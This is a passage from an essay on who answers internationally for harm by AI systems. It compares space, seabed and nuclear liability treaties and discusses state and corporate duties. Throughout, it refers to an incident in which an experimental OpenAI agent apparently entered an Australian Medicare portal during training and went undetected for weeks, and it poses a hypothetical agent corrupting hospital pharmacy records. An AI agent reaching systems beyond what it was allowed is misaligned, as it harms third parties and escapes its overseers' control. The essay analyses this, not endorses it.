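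An advisory opinion would avoid some of these problems. The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice a legal question without the consent of the states concerned, and the court can answer before anyone has been harmed. Vanuatu, a Pacific country of some 300,000 people, led the campaign for the climate opinion. The Assembly requested it in March 2023, and the court delivered it 28 months later.

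## Treaties that make states answer for private operators in space, at sea and in nuclear power

Under a due diligence standard, an injured country must prove what another government should have known and done. For space, the deep seabed and nuclear power, states agreed in advance who would answer for private operators, but in three different ways. A state answers for its companies' spacecraft much as it does for its own. A state that sponsors a seabed miner answers only for its own failure to supervise. After a nuclear accident, the reactor's operator pays whether or not it was at fault, and in many countries public funds cover some of what the operator can't.

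### Space

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of companies and other private bodies. The state must also authorise a company's activities and keep supervising them. A government that receives a complaint about a private satellite therefore can't reply that the company isn't part of the state, which is the usual answer under general international law.

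Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by an object if the state launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so several states may be liable for one satellite. The article doesn't mention fault or a wrongful act, and its relationship to Article VI is unclear, according to the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages*.

The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention, added the details. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable, so the victim needn't show that anyone was careless. If the object hits another state's spacecraft, the launching state pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. Lawyers usually explain the difference by saying that people on the ground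 take no part in space activity, while anyone who launches a satellite accepts some of the risk.

"Damage" in the convention means death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Compensation has no ceiling and should restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the accident. The victim's government makes the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year, and nobody has to sue in the launching state's courts first. If a year of negotiation fails, either side can demand a three-member claims commission. The commission's award is binding only if both governments have agreed to that. Otherwise they need only consider it in good faith, a compromise negotiators reached because the Soviet Union would not accept compulsory arbitration.

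Governments have formally invoked the convention only once, according to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)*. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million in 1981. The satellite belonged to the Soviet state, so no claim under the convention has yet involved a private company.

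A government that may have to pay for damage its companies cause has a reason to make them buy insurance. The United States requires launch companies to hold insurance, or prove that they can pay, for up to $500 million in third-party claims.

### China's complaint about Starlink

On 3 December 2021 China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations reported two close encounters between the Chinese space station and Starlink internet satellites, which the American company SpaceX operates (*Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles*, 2021). In May and June 2021 one satellite descended from about 555 kilometres to about 382, close to the station's altitude of roughly 390, and on 1 July the station moved to avoid it. The station moved again on 21 October to avoid a second satellite, which was manoeuvring continuously, so China could not predict its path.

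The note cited Article V of the treaty, which requires states to report dangers to astronauts, and asked the Secretary-General to remind every member of Article VI. Beijing's public complaint was also against the US government, which a Chinese spokesman accused of ignoring its treaty obligations (AFP, *China slams US after space station 'close encounters' with Musk's satellites*, 2021).

The United States answered China's complaint itself instead of referring China to SpaceX. In a *Note verbale* of 28 January 2022, the US mission affirmed that the country respected its obligations under the treaty. It said the United States was "committed to sustainable, rules-based activities in outer space", whether governments or private firms carried them out, according to the English text quoted in FLYING's *U.S. Responds to China's Complaints Over Starlink Satellites*. In the rest of the reply, the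 mission disputed the facts. It said that US Space Command, the military command that tracks objects in orbit, had sent no emergency warning because it had not calculated a high probability of collision in either case. It added that the United States knew of no earlier Chinese attempt to raise the matter.

China maintained it had emailed the American authorities several times without an answer, SpaceNews reported. Its foreign ministry added that the United States had no right to decide alone how close was too close (Space Daily's *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* (2022)). Nobody resolved either point, since the treaty provides no court or inspector to establish what happened. China could not have claimed compensation either, because moving a space station isn't damage as the convention defines it. Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute,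 said diplomatic notes would not fill the gaps in space governance, according to Breaking Defense's *US rejects charge that Starlink satellites endangered China's space station*.

China still received a reply on the record from the United States, the company's home state, eight weeks after sending its note, and neither government disputed that the United States was the right one to ask. Australia has not publicly received a comparable response over the Medicare breach. The US government could also use its own tracking data to answer China. Nothing on the public record suggests that any American agency could have checked OpenAI's account of its training run in the same way.

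### The deep seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction ("the Area") to be the common heritage of mankind. A company that wants to mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an organisation in Jamaica to which all the convention's members belong. It must also be sponsored by a member state whose nationality it has or that effectively controls it.

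Nauru, a Pacific island state of some 12,000 people, had agreed to sponsor a mining company, then realised that one accident might cost more than it could pay. It prompted the Authority to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for an opinion. The resulting opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), explains the responsibilities a sponsoring state takes on.

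A sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that its contractor follows the rules, which the Chamber read as a duty of due diligence. A sponsor is liable only if the contractor caused damage, the sponsor failed in its own duties, and the claimant proves that this failure led to the damage. A sponsor that has adopted reasonably appropriate laws and administrative measures is not liable, even if its contractor broke the rules and caused harm.

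This is much less than a launching state owes for damage on the ground, but it is more precise than the general duty. The Chamber held that the standard may become stricter as scientific knowledge improves. Sponsors must also apply a precautionary approach, ensure that contractors assess environmental impacts, and make sure that victims of pollution can seek compensation. The Authority's regulations make the precautionary approach binding, while in most other fields lawyers still argue about whether it binds anyone.

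The Chamber rejected a lower general standard for poor countries. It feared that companies from rich states would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape regulation, and it warned against sponsors "of convenience", by analogy with ships that sail under the flag of whichever country regulates them least. An AI company could similarly move its training runs to a country with few rules.

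The arrangement is weak when a contractor can't pay. If a subsidiary with few assets causes great damage and its sponsoring state has been diligent, the victims may recover nothing from either. The Chamber therefore suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. Draft rules for commercial mining include a compensation fund, but the Authority's council delayed the rules again in July 2026, as Eco-Business reported in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

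### The American route around the seabed regime

The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention. It regulates mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction through its own 1980 statute, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the act, and in January 2026 the responsible agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issued a rule that lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together.

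The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed, up from about 25,000 in its previous proposal. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold part of the requested area under contracts with the Authority, and that mining with American permission alone arguably violates customary law.

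In September conservation groups challenged NOAA's certification of The Metals Company's exploration application, alleging that the agency had kept the supporting documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). In November the company expected a decision on its combined application by mid-December. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) describes this as a permit decision, but Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée* shows that it concerns certification, an earlier step. NOAA official Erik Noble told an industry conference that a first commercial permit would follow within 12 months, according to Amanda van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea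 Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

If the permit is granted, the company will have a Canadian parent, an American licence, and Nauru and Tonga as sponsors for some of the same seabed. After an accident, the United States could say it never accepted a sponsor's duties, while Nauru and Tonga could say they never authorised the American operation. The general duty of due diligence would still apply, but a breach would be hard to prove.

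The 2011 opinion was written with weak sponsors in mind, but a very strong state, the United States, has opened the most serious way out of the regime. That is a bad precedent for any AI treaty the United States doesn't join, because other members could accept careful duties of supervision and those duties would not cover the companies best able to cause serious harm.

### Nuclear power

For nuclear accidents, states put the main duty to pay on the company that operates the reactor. Western European governments adopted the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 offered a similar system to countries worldwide. Under both, the operator is strictly liable, so a victim has to prove that the accident caused the damage but not that the operator was careless. Victims can normally sue only the operator, a rule lawyers call channelling, so they can't claim against the firm that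 designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve.

Victims benefit because they know whom to sue, one country's courts hear all the claims, and the operator must carry insurance or another financial guarantee. In return, the conventions allow a cap on what the operator owes and set deadlines for claims. The Paris Convention also excuses the operator if the accident results from armed conflict, civil war or insurrection.

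European members of the Paris system have added public money above the operator's share. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a study of how to compensate victims of cross-border AI harm, describes three layers: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, then €500 million from the state where the reactor stands, then €300 million from the member states together. The total of €1.5 billion is a small fraction of the more than 10 trillion yen that the Fukushima plant's owner paid out after the 2011 accident. Japanese law doesn't cap an operator's liability, so the owner had to keep paying, largely with money advanced by the government.

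The United States created its own scheme in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Tran recounts that private companies had been reluctant to build reactors because insurers would not cover an accident of unknown size and the government did not want unlimited liability for a private business. The Act originally combined about $60 million of private insurance with up to $500 million from the federal government, and capped liability at the total. It left fault to the law of each American state, but later amendments made companies give up most of their defences after a serious accident.

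Congress has since replaced most of the public money with a pool that every reactor owner must pay into after a serious accident anywhere in the country. Insurance and the pool together now provide roughly $16 billion. If damages exceed that, Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but not to pay it. The scheme's biggest test so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million.

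Governments' duty to license and inspect nuclear plants comes from the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, not from the liability conventions. Those conventions do little for victims when the country where the accident happens has not joined. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and it paid nothing to the European countries where fallout contaminated farmland. It had also kept the accident from its neighbours until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation. Within five months of the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that may affect them, but no treaty required anyone to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

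### One accident under three sets of rules

| | Space | Deep seabed | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The launching state | The contractor | The operator and its insurer |
| Is fault needed? | No for damage on the ground; yes in orbit | The contractor must have acted wrongfully; the sponsor pays only for its own failure | No |
| Must the state supervise? | Yes, continuously | Yes, through suitable laws and administrative measures | Yes, under a separate safety convention |
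| What remains uncovered | Harm to the launching state's own nationals; any award that a state declines to follow | Damage by a contractor that can't pay, if the sponsor was diligent | Damage above the caps, late claims, and many victims of accidents in non-member states |

Suppose an AI agent run by a Californian company enters the network of a Portuguese hospital group and corrupts its pharmacy records. Two patients die after receiving the wrong drugs. The hospitals spend €50 million on repairs and lose income from cancelled operations.

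Under rules like those for space, Portugal would present its claim to the US government, and the families would not have to sue in California. Portugal would have to show that the agent caused the damage, but not that the company or any American official was careless. Compensation would cover the deaths and the damaged equipment. Coverage of corrupted data and lost income is less certain, because they don't fit easily into a definition of damage written for falling debris. The US government could ask for a reduction if the hospitals had been grossly negligent about security. If it refused to pay, Portugal could obtain little more than a commission's recommendation.

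The company might argue that the hospital network is more like another satellite than a house on the ground, since anyone who connects a computer to the internet accepts some risk of intrusion. If states accepted this argument, Portugal would have to prove fault. The argument seems weak for a hospital, whose patients have not accepted that risk, but it would be stronger if one AI company's agent damaged another company's agent.

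Under seabed rules, the hospitals would claim against the company, which could easily pay €50 million if it were one of today's large developers. The US government would owe something only if Portugal proved that American regulation was inadequate and that better regulation would have prevented the intrusion. If a small company couldn't pay, or a disaster ruined a large one, the hospitals and the families would bear the loss as long as the United States had supervised the company diligently.

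Nuclear rules would probably get money to the families fastest. The company would be liable even if it wasn't at fault, an insurer would back that liability, and the damages would be well below the cap. Identifying the operator would be difficult, though. A reactor has one licence holder, but the agent might use one company's model on another's servers, inside a product that a third firm sold to a fourth. Tran warns that channelling liability to the firm closest to the user could burden small businesses that can't absorb it, particularly in poorer countries. Channelling it to the developer would avoid that, but the developer may have no control over what others build with its model.

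The parties would also dispute which court should hear the case. The nuclear conventions generally give jurisdiction to the country where the accident occurred. For an AI agent, that could be the location of the data centre in Texas or of the hospital in Lisbon. If the same agent had entered hospitals in thirty countries, all the victims would have to share one capped sum.

### Why states accepted these rules

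When diplomats drafted the Outer Space Treaty, almost everything in orbit belonged to the American or Soviet government. The Soviet Union had first proposed that only states should operate in space. The United States objected, partly because its companies were already interested. In 1962 AT&T had paid NASA, the American space agency, to launch its Telstar communications satellite. The two sides agreed that companies could take part if their governments took responsibility for them. There were so few private satellites that this promise placed little burden on Washington. Both superpowers also stood to gain from liability rules, since each had the other's satellites passing overhead.

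Seabed rules came before any commercial mining. Companies wanted a secure right to a marked-out area, and the states sponsoring them took on a duty that a careful government could meet. Nuclear companies would not build without a limit on their liability, so governments could demand insurance and strict liability in exchange.

All three activities were also fairly easy to locate. Radar can track launches, mining contracts specify coordinates, and the locations of reactors are public knowledge.

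These conditions only partly hold for AI. Few companies can train a frontier model, so a rule for developers would cover a small, identifiable group. But thousands of businesses deploy agents, and anyone can modify a model whose developer has published its parameters. A large data centre is hard to hide, but observers can't tell from the building what an agent inside it is doing. Even OpenAI took almost two months to discover the Medicare intrusion.

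States also do not dominate frontier AI as they once dominated spaceflight. The United States would have to accept liability for an industry that it neither owns nor runs, and because it is home to several of the leading companies, it would expect to pay more claims than most countries. State dominance may have been necessary to get the space rule adopted, but the rule still applies now that private companies carry out most American launches. The United States answered for Starlink, for example. For AI, governments would have to agree on such a rule after the industry had become private and valuable, which is much harder.

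Governments also cannot easily repeat the nuclear bargain. AI companies already sell their products around the world without a liability cap, so a cap is worth less to them than it was to reactor builders in 1957. They might value a cap more after a ruinous court award or if insurers refused to cover them.

### Proposals to use these models for AI

The most detailed proposals draw on the nuclear model. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argues that frontier developers should be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He would make insurance compulsory, partly because a company facing damages far beyond its assets has too little reason to prevent them. He also expects insurers to monitor the companies they cover and press for better safety, as they did with reactors. Tran cites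 a November 2025 report in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio calls on governments to force AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance.

Tran finds the public layers of the nuclear system harder to justify for AI. If taxpayers covered the largest losses while companies kept the profits, developers would have less reason to be careful, and countries might compete to offer them the most generous protection. The case for public money is stronger where a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits from it directly. Tran does not design a treaty and thinks rivalry between the United States and China would make one difficult to negotiate. But a state could adopt the private layers on its own and leave the international fund for later.

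At a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October 2026, American lawyers and policy researchers discussed a Price-Anderson scheme for AI (Keith 2026, *Panel*). They saw two obstacles: AI changes too quickly for insurers to price the risk with confidence, and different companies' systems may share the same vulnerabilities. Shared vulnerabilities would be a particular problem for a pool like the one American reactor owners have, which relies on the other owners being able to pay when one plant has an accident. If a single flaw caused agents from several AI companies to fail in the same week, those companies would all face claims of their own just when they were supposed to help cover one another's.

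## The political argument that the home state must answer

No treaty makes the United States responsible for its AI companies, and on the public facts Australia would probably lose a claim under general international law. The United States could still owe Australia something on moral or political grounds. There are four such grounds for holding a company's home state responsible: it charters and protects the company, gains strategically from the company's success, can compel the company in ways nobody else can, and can make lasting agreements with other states. These grounds support different duties, and each has its own weakness.

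### Why the home state

OpenAI can own property, sign contracts and sue because American law treats it as a legal person. In *Reply to Critics*, the political theorist Sean Fleming notes that for the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, corporations could have representatives only as the sovereign permitted. Hobbes likened the loss of a corporation's founding letters to capital punishment. Delaware, which charters OpenAI and many other American companies, keeps a version of this power. Its attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses it. American law also gives shareholders limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. If an AI company did more damage than it could pay for, this rule, which the home state made, would leave the victims to bear the rest.

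Chartering a company is, by itself, a weak reason to hold a state responsible for what the company does abroad. Delaware has chartered more than two million companies and other legal entities, and hardly anyone thinks the United States must answer to foreigners for all of them. The case is stronger when the state also shields its companies from foreign regulation. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines and rules burden American technology companies. A government that discourages other countries from regulating its companies takes away one of the ways those countries can protect themselves, so it has more reason to protect them itself.

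American governments have openly sought strategic gain from AI. An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". Frontier companies give the United States military and intelligence tools, tax revenue, and influence over countries that come to depend on their models. It seems fair for a country that benefits from a dangerous activity to share the burden when that activity injures outsiders.

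Bukovansky and her colleagues make a similar argument about climate change in *Special Responsibilities*. According to Stephen Walt's review of the book (2013), they argue that the United States must help because its emissions did much to create the problem, because it has the means, and because it can act without impoverishing its own people. The United States also has the means to supervise its AI companies, and could easily afford to. But its causal role is smaller, since companies built the models and the government allowed and encouraged them. Australia also gains from American AI, and wants more of it. Benefiting from AI is therefore a better reason for a state to contribute to the technology's general costs than for it to be blamed for one accident.

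Prevention depends most on the power to compel. American authorities can demand a company's logs, stop a training run and prosecute its executives. Other governments have some power too, and the European Union can heavily fine companies that sell AI models there. But its AI Act mainly regulates systems that companies sell or put to use in Europe, and the model that entered the Medicare portal was experimental and for internal use. The home state is often the only government that can intervene in time when a company does research inside its own systems.

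Walt quotes the book's general principle, which gives special responsibilities to the "states and nonstate actors" best able to help the people most vulnerable to a risk. That wording could cover OpenAI as well as the United States. But prevention is more the home state's responsibility than OpenAI's, because the state can bind every company in the country at once, while OpenAI can restrain only itself and may fall behind its rivals if it does.

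The same difference matters when governments negotiate. A company's contracts can outlast its chief executive, but OpenAI can't make promises for Anthropic or for a company that nobody has founded yet. A state can bind all the companies under its jurisdiction, including future ones, by passing a law. Alpert's *US v China*, a 2026 opinion article, presents President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington as an opportunity for the two leading AI powers to agree on safeguards. No American company could have offered Xi an agreement covering all the others. States do sometimes break or withdraw from their commitments, and the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Nor does being the right party to negotiate with make a state guilty of wrongdoing.

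The grounds can also point to different countries. If a Delaware company trained its models in Abu Dhabi, the United States would have chartered it and would probably gain most from its success, while the United Arab Emirates could cut the power to the data centre.

### How a state can owe anything

Officials who ignored a danger may have left office by the time it causes harm, and most citizens had no part in the decision. It is therefore not obvious whom Australia is blaming when it blames "the United States". Toni Erskine (2001), in *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents*, argues that an institution can have moral duties of its own if it can make decisions and act on them. Such an institution keeps its identity when its members change, and has a procedure for reaching decisions that may differ from what any member wanted. Most states qualify, and so do large companies,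 so holding a state responsible for how it supervises a company doesn't excuse the company's own conduct.

Fleming argues that a state can be responsible without having anything like a mind. His *Leviathan on a Leash* borrows Hobbes's idea that a state resembles a character in a play. Presidents and officials are the actors, and what they do in the role counts as the state's action. The character remains when the actors change. Fleming's *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash* uses treaties as an example. If treaty obligations belonged to the government that signed the treaty, they would lapse when that government lost office.

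In the Cambridge Political Affairs interview *Why the Leviathan needs a leash*, Fleming sums up his theory by saying that states are responsible for the actions of their authorised representatives. Neither OpenAI's engineers nor their agent represent the United States, so on this theory too the Medicare breach was not an American act. Alpert says that the breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems causing hostile actions with no political decision behind them. No official decided that an agent should enter an Australian server, but officials did decide how far to regulate experiments with such agents, and Fleming's theory attributes those decisions to the United States. It is less clear whether a failure to decide should also be attributed to the United States, though it probably should if deciding was part of an official's job.

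A complaint about what American officials did in 2026 would therefore remain valid against the next president. Fleming requires only that a substantial number of a government's subjects accept it as legitimate, whether or not it is a good government. If only decent governments could bind their states, he argues, authoritarian states would never be responsible for anything. On his account, China and the United States would have to answer on the same terms for how they supervise their AI companies.

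### Governments that cannot follow their laboratories

A state may be able to deliberate and act in general but unable to perform a particular duty. Erskine illustrates this with "quasi-states", a term the political scientist Robert Jackson used in 1990 for countries that others recognise as sovereign but whose governments have little capacity to govern. Somalia remained a sovereign state in law after its central government collapsed in 1991, but there was no point in demanding that it police its coast. A Carnegie Council essay on climate duties reports that in later work Erskine blames institutions only when they are not too weak or constrained to fulfil their moral duties.

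A government that can't follow what its AI laboratories do is in a similar position to Somalia, but only in that one field. During the Medicare breach, the United States had legal authority over OpenAI but, as far as the public record shows, did not know what the company's agent was doing. If lack of capacity excuses Somalia, the United States might claim the same excuse.

The answer depends on why the capacity is missing. Somalia could not simply hire a coastguard, but the United States has the money and authority to hire engineers, require companies to report and send inspectors, so its ignorance is at least partly a choice. The complaint then shifts from its failure to stop the intrusion to its failure to acquire the means of detecting such things. This complaint grows stronger if the government pleads ignorance year after year.

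Some of the ignorance may be harder to remedy. OpenAI itself missed the intrusion at first, and an inspector who read everything its staff had read in June would have known no more than they did. It would be pointless to require a government to understand what nobody understands, but the government can still decide whether to permit an experiment that nobody can follow, and on what conditions.

The quasi-state comparison fits small home states better. Walt notes that in global finance, where private firms and informal networks matter so much, it is no longer clear that any single actor is responsible. Iceland had this problem in 2008. It was a rich, well-governed country of some 320,000 people, but its three largest banks had grown to nearly ten times the size of its economy, and its supervisors could not keep up with them. If a frontier AI company were based in a country that small, the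 government could have the same trouble, and might do better to share supervision with larger states than to promise it alone.

### Can a company borrow a great power's permission to impose risk?

A government might defend its companies by arguing that somebody must lead in AI, that the world is safer if a responsible great power does, and that other countries must put up with some danger as a result. It would be claiming permission to impose risk, meaning a justification for exposing people to danger without their individual consent. Great powers have made such claims before. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped radioactive fallout on inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. The United States administered the islands on behalf of the United Nations, and the islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests. The American government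 replied that its security and that of its allies required the tests. The UN's Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, and the tests continued until 1958.

Even if such claims are sometimes justified, it doesn't follow that a private company may rely on them.

1. A great power's role gives it some permission to impose risk on outsiders for the sake of international order.
2. The permission covers only what the power does for that purpose.
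3. It lasts only while the power answers to the people and states it exposes.
4. Another party can share the permission only if it meets both of those conditions.
5. A company that races its rivals for revenue or technical leadership is pursuing its own ends, and it does not answer to the foreigners it exposes.
6. So the permission does not pass to the company.

Steps 2 and 3 have some support in the literature. Bull pairs special rights with managerial duties, and both he and Bukovansky's group treat acceptance by other states as important. Step 1 goes further than they do. Bull wrote of special rights, and Walt observes that governments sometimes use talk of special responsibility to exempt a great power from norms that weaker states must follow, but neither claims that great powers may endanger others. Steps 4 to 6 are a reconstruction, not taken from any of these writers.

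Someone who rejects step 1 will still reach the conclusion, since a state can't pass on a permission it never had. Step 5 is easier to dispute. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and some of its staff surely mean it. But the company decides for itself what the mission requires, and Australians have no say in that decision.

Step 4 is compatible with civil aviation, in which airlines make money by flying over people, some of whom have never agreed to it, and almost nobody thinks the airlines do wrong. This permission depends on a risk that regulators have measured and made very small, on inspections, and on an arrangement among states. It doesn't depend on great-power status, because Luxembourg can license an airline just as the United States can. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, a scheduled international service needs the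 permission of each country it flies over or into, and the country where an accident happens holds the inquiry. OpenAI's agent had no such permission from Australia, and Australia depended on the company for an account of what the agent had done.

The aviation arrangement also relies on regulators checking manufacturers' work. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. They accepted the American certificate only as long as they trusted the supervision behind it.

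Privateers are a harder case for the argument, because a state did pass on a permission to do harm, and to people who were openly out for profit. In the War of 1812, the US government commissioned hundreds of private ships to capture British merchant vessels and keep the proceeds. But Congress required a privateer's owners to post a bond of $5,000 or $10,000, depending on the size of the crew. A court had to rule each capture lawful before the captors could sell the ship, and could make them pay damages for a wrongful seizure. Other countries also treated a privateer's conduct as a matter for the government that had commissioned it. When French privateers seized American merchant ships in the 1790s, the United States complained to France. The system was still open to abuse, and in 1856 the main European powers agreed to abolish it.

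Both cases show that step 4 is too strict. Airlines and privateers are allowed to pursue private gain, so a company's motives matter less than the argument supposes. A better version of the step would let a private party share the permission if a public authority has expressly granted it, sets its limits, checks that the party keeps within them, and answers to those exposed. The conclusion would still hold for frontier AI companies today, mainly because nobody has accepted the duty to answer, but it need not always hold. The United States could give these companies something like a privateer's commission, and it would then have to answer complaints about them from those exposed.

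### Claiming leadership without control

A government cannot easily celebrate its country's lead in AI while saying that the companies are private and beyond its control. If national leadership is the reason other countries should tolerate the risk, the government is relying on the companies to perform part of its own role, and it should answer for how they do it. If the companies are simply private businesses, other countries have no more reason to tolerate their risks than those of a chemical manufacturer. Australia could then fine, ban or prosecute them, and Washington would have little reason to treat this as an attack on the United States.

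The US government could try to avoid responsibility by saying that "leadership" in AI is only a source of national pride, like Hollywood, whose films nobody expects presidents to answer for. That defense fails once the government asks other countries to accept danger, or to leave its companies alone, on the grounds that American leadership is good for them.

A government can also accept control in part. It might say that it is responsible for its rules and inspections but not for everything an agent does, much as a state that sponsors a deep-sea miner is responsible for its own supervision. This seems the most defensible position for the United States, but it requires rules and inspections to exist, so the government can't also claim that regulation is not its job.

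### Unforeseen harm and blameless taxpayers

A home state might object that nobody can fairly answer for what nobody could foresee. The Medicare intrusion surprised even OpenAI.

This is a good defence against blame for the June breach, but a weaker one against other duties. People who permit an experiment whose course they can't predict know that it is unpredictable, so they can prepare by limiting what it can reach, arranging insurance and deciding who will warn the victims. People still disagree about whether a state should help repair harm that it neither intended nor could have predicted. Those who think only those at fault owe repair will say no, while those who think whoever profits from a risk should cover its losses will say yes, as states did when they accepted liability for falling satellites. Even the first group could agree that the United States should prevent the next breach,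 because that duty comes from its ability to act.

The other common objection is that a state's only money is its citizens', so a nurse in Ohio would have to help pay even though she did not train the model or vote on the experiment. Fleming calls state responsibility tragic for this reason, and he accepts that it looks like guilt by association by the standards of personal morality. He defends it as legitimate by the standards of political ethics, which depend on authorisation and representation.

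He also distinguishes between diffuse and burdensome costs. In the interview with Cambridge Political Affairs, he gives the example of a state that owes a million dollars, which is so little of its budget that no citizen will notice or have a compelling reason to object. The cost of replacing the Medicare portal would be similarly diffuse for the United States. Greece's debts in the financial crisis were burdensome, and they were hardest to justify to young Greeks, whose parents' governments had done most of the borrowing. A catastrophe caused by an AI system could leave a state with similarly burdensome debts.

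Iceland shows how people react to the burdensome kind of responsibility. When the private Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in October 2008, more than 300,000 British and Dutch savers had money in its online accounts. Their governments compensated them and asked Iceland to repay about €4 billion, or over €12,000 for each Icelander. Icelandic voters rejected repayment terms in two referendums, and in 2013 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled that Iceland had not broken its obligations on deposit guarantees. The British and Dutch governments eventually recovered the money from the bank's assets.

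That outcome suggests that the best reply to the objection is to make the company pay first. If it had to carry insurance, as reactor operators do, taxpayers would contribute only if that money ran out. Fleming would also limit the state's liability to repairing the harm, and leave punishment to the courts that try individuals. He warns that even reparations can be excessive, as he thinks they were for Iraq, which had to pay more than $50 billion after invading Kuwait. But if the company can't pay and its home state won't, the loss falls on the victims and on taxpayers in their country, who had even less say over the company than the nurse in Ohio did.

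Walt doubts that such moral arguments move great powers much. Few great powers behave as these arguments require, and he expects cooperation mainly when the strongest states see that it serves their interests. The United States may have such an interest here. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory got into an American hospital network, Washington would expect an answer from Beijing, but Beijing would have little reason to heed that demand if Washington had always left its allies to deal with OpenAI themselves.

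## The argument that AI companies take on duties like those of states

If Washington leaves its allies to deal with OpenAI themselves, those allies may fairly ask whether OpenAI owes them some of what a state would. A company might have such duties because it is the only party able to prevent a harm, because it does work that normally belongs to a government, or because it has so much influence on world affairs. These reasons support different duties, and not all of them apply to frontier AI companies, though people often merge them into the slogan that power brings responsibility.

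### Companies able to prevent harm

*Special Responsibilities* makes the broadest version of the argument from capacity, applying it to companies as well as states. Bukovansky and her colleagues criticize earlier theorists for assigning special duties only to great powers. In stating their own principle, they stress that the people most at risk depend entirely or largely on what the capable party does (p. 222). Services Australia depended on OpenAI in this way between 11 August and 10 September 2026 because, as far as anyone has shown, nobody outside the company knew about the Medicare intrusion. Under this principle, OpenAI had a special duty to warn the agency, whatever the law required.

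The philosopher Onora O'Neill reached a similar position by asking who has to act when a state can't. In *Agents of Justice*, O'Neill (2001) observed that writers on global justice tend to assume that states are the primary agents of justice and that everyone else contributes mainly by obeying just laws. That assumption fails where the state is unjust or too weak to make such laws work. A mining company in a collapsing state, for example, may have to do very little to comply with the law. O'Neill also rejected the reply that companies exist only to make money. She wrote that they usually have several aims and can plainly use their influence to support justice or injustice.

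The United States is not a weak state, so her argument does not transfer directly to OpenAI. In the Medicare case, however, the state that most needed help was Australia, which is well governed but could not see inside an American company's training runs. Williams (2018), in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, extends the argument to governments that are unwilling to secure justice. This version would cover a home state that could regulate its AI companies but chooses not to. It needs a safeguard so that a government cannot escape a duty by neglecting it, and the obvious one is to treat the company's duty as additional to the state's.

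Williams thinks capacity alone is a poor guide to who should act. It ignores how much of a burden acting would be, and it penalises parties that saved their resources while it excuses those that squandered them. Almost everyone can contribute something to almost any remedy, so the duty is shared so widely that nobody feels bound by it. Google's security engineers could probably have helped Services Australia as well as OpenAI's could, but hardly anyone would say that Google owed Australia that help.

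To fix this, Williams adds participation in the harm. He imagines people trapped in a burning building. Bystanders would look first to a trained firefighter, whose role it is to help, and then to whoever was strongest. If they learned that one of them had started the fire, they would want to push that person to the front. In his hardest variation, the person who started it uses a wheelchair and can't carry anyone out. A small firm could be in that position if it modified a published model, lost control of it and lacked the staff and money to repair the damage. It could still tell the victims what it had done, while larger companies and governments did the repairs. OpenAI had both the capacity to warn Australia and a causal role in the intrusion, so it had a duty to warn whichever of the two matters more.

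### Companies that do a government's work

In *Multinational Corporations and Global Justice*, Florian Wettstein (2009) argues that large multinational companies have human rights obligations because they are quasi-governmental institutions, able to shape how a society works without anyone effectively challenging them. David Karp argues in *Responsibility for Human Rights* that all moral agents must respect human rights, but only actors that are public in the relevant sense have a duty to protect people or provide for them. On his account, a company becomes public in this sense by taking on an authoritative role and supplying public goods to a particular group.

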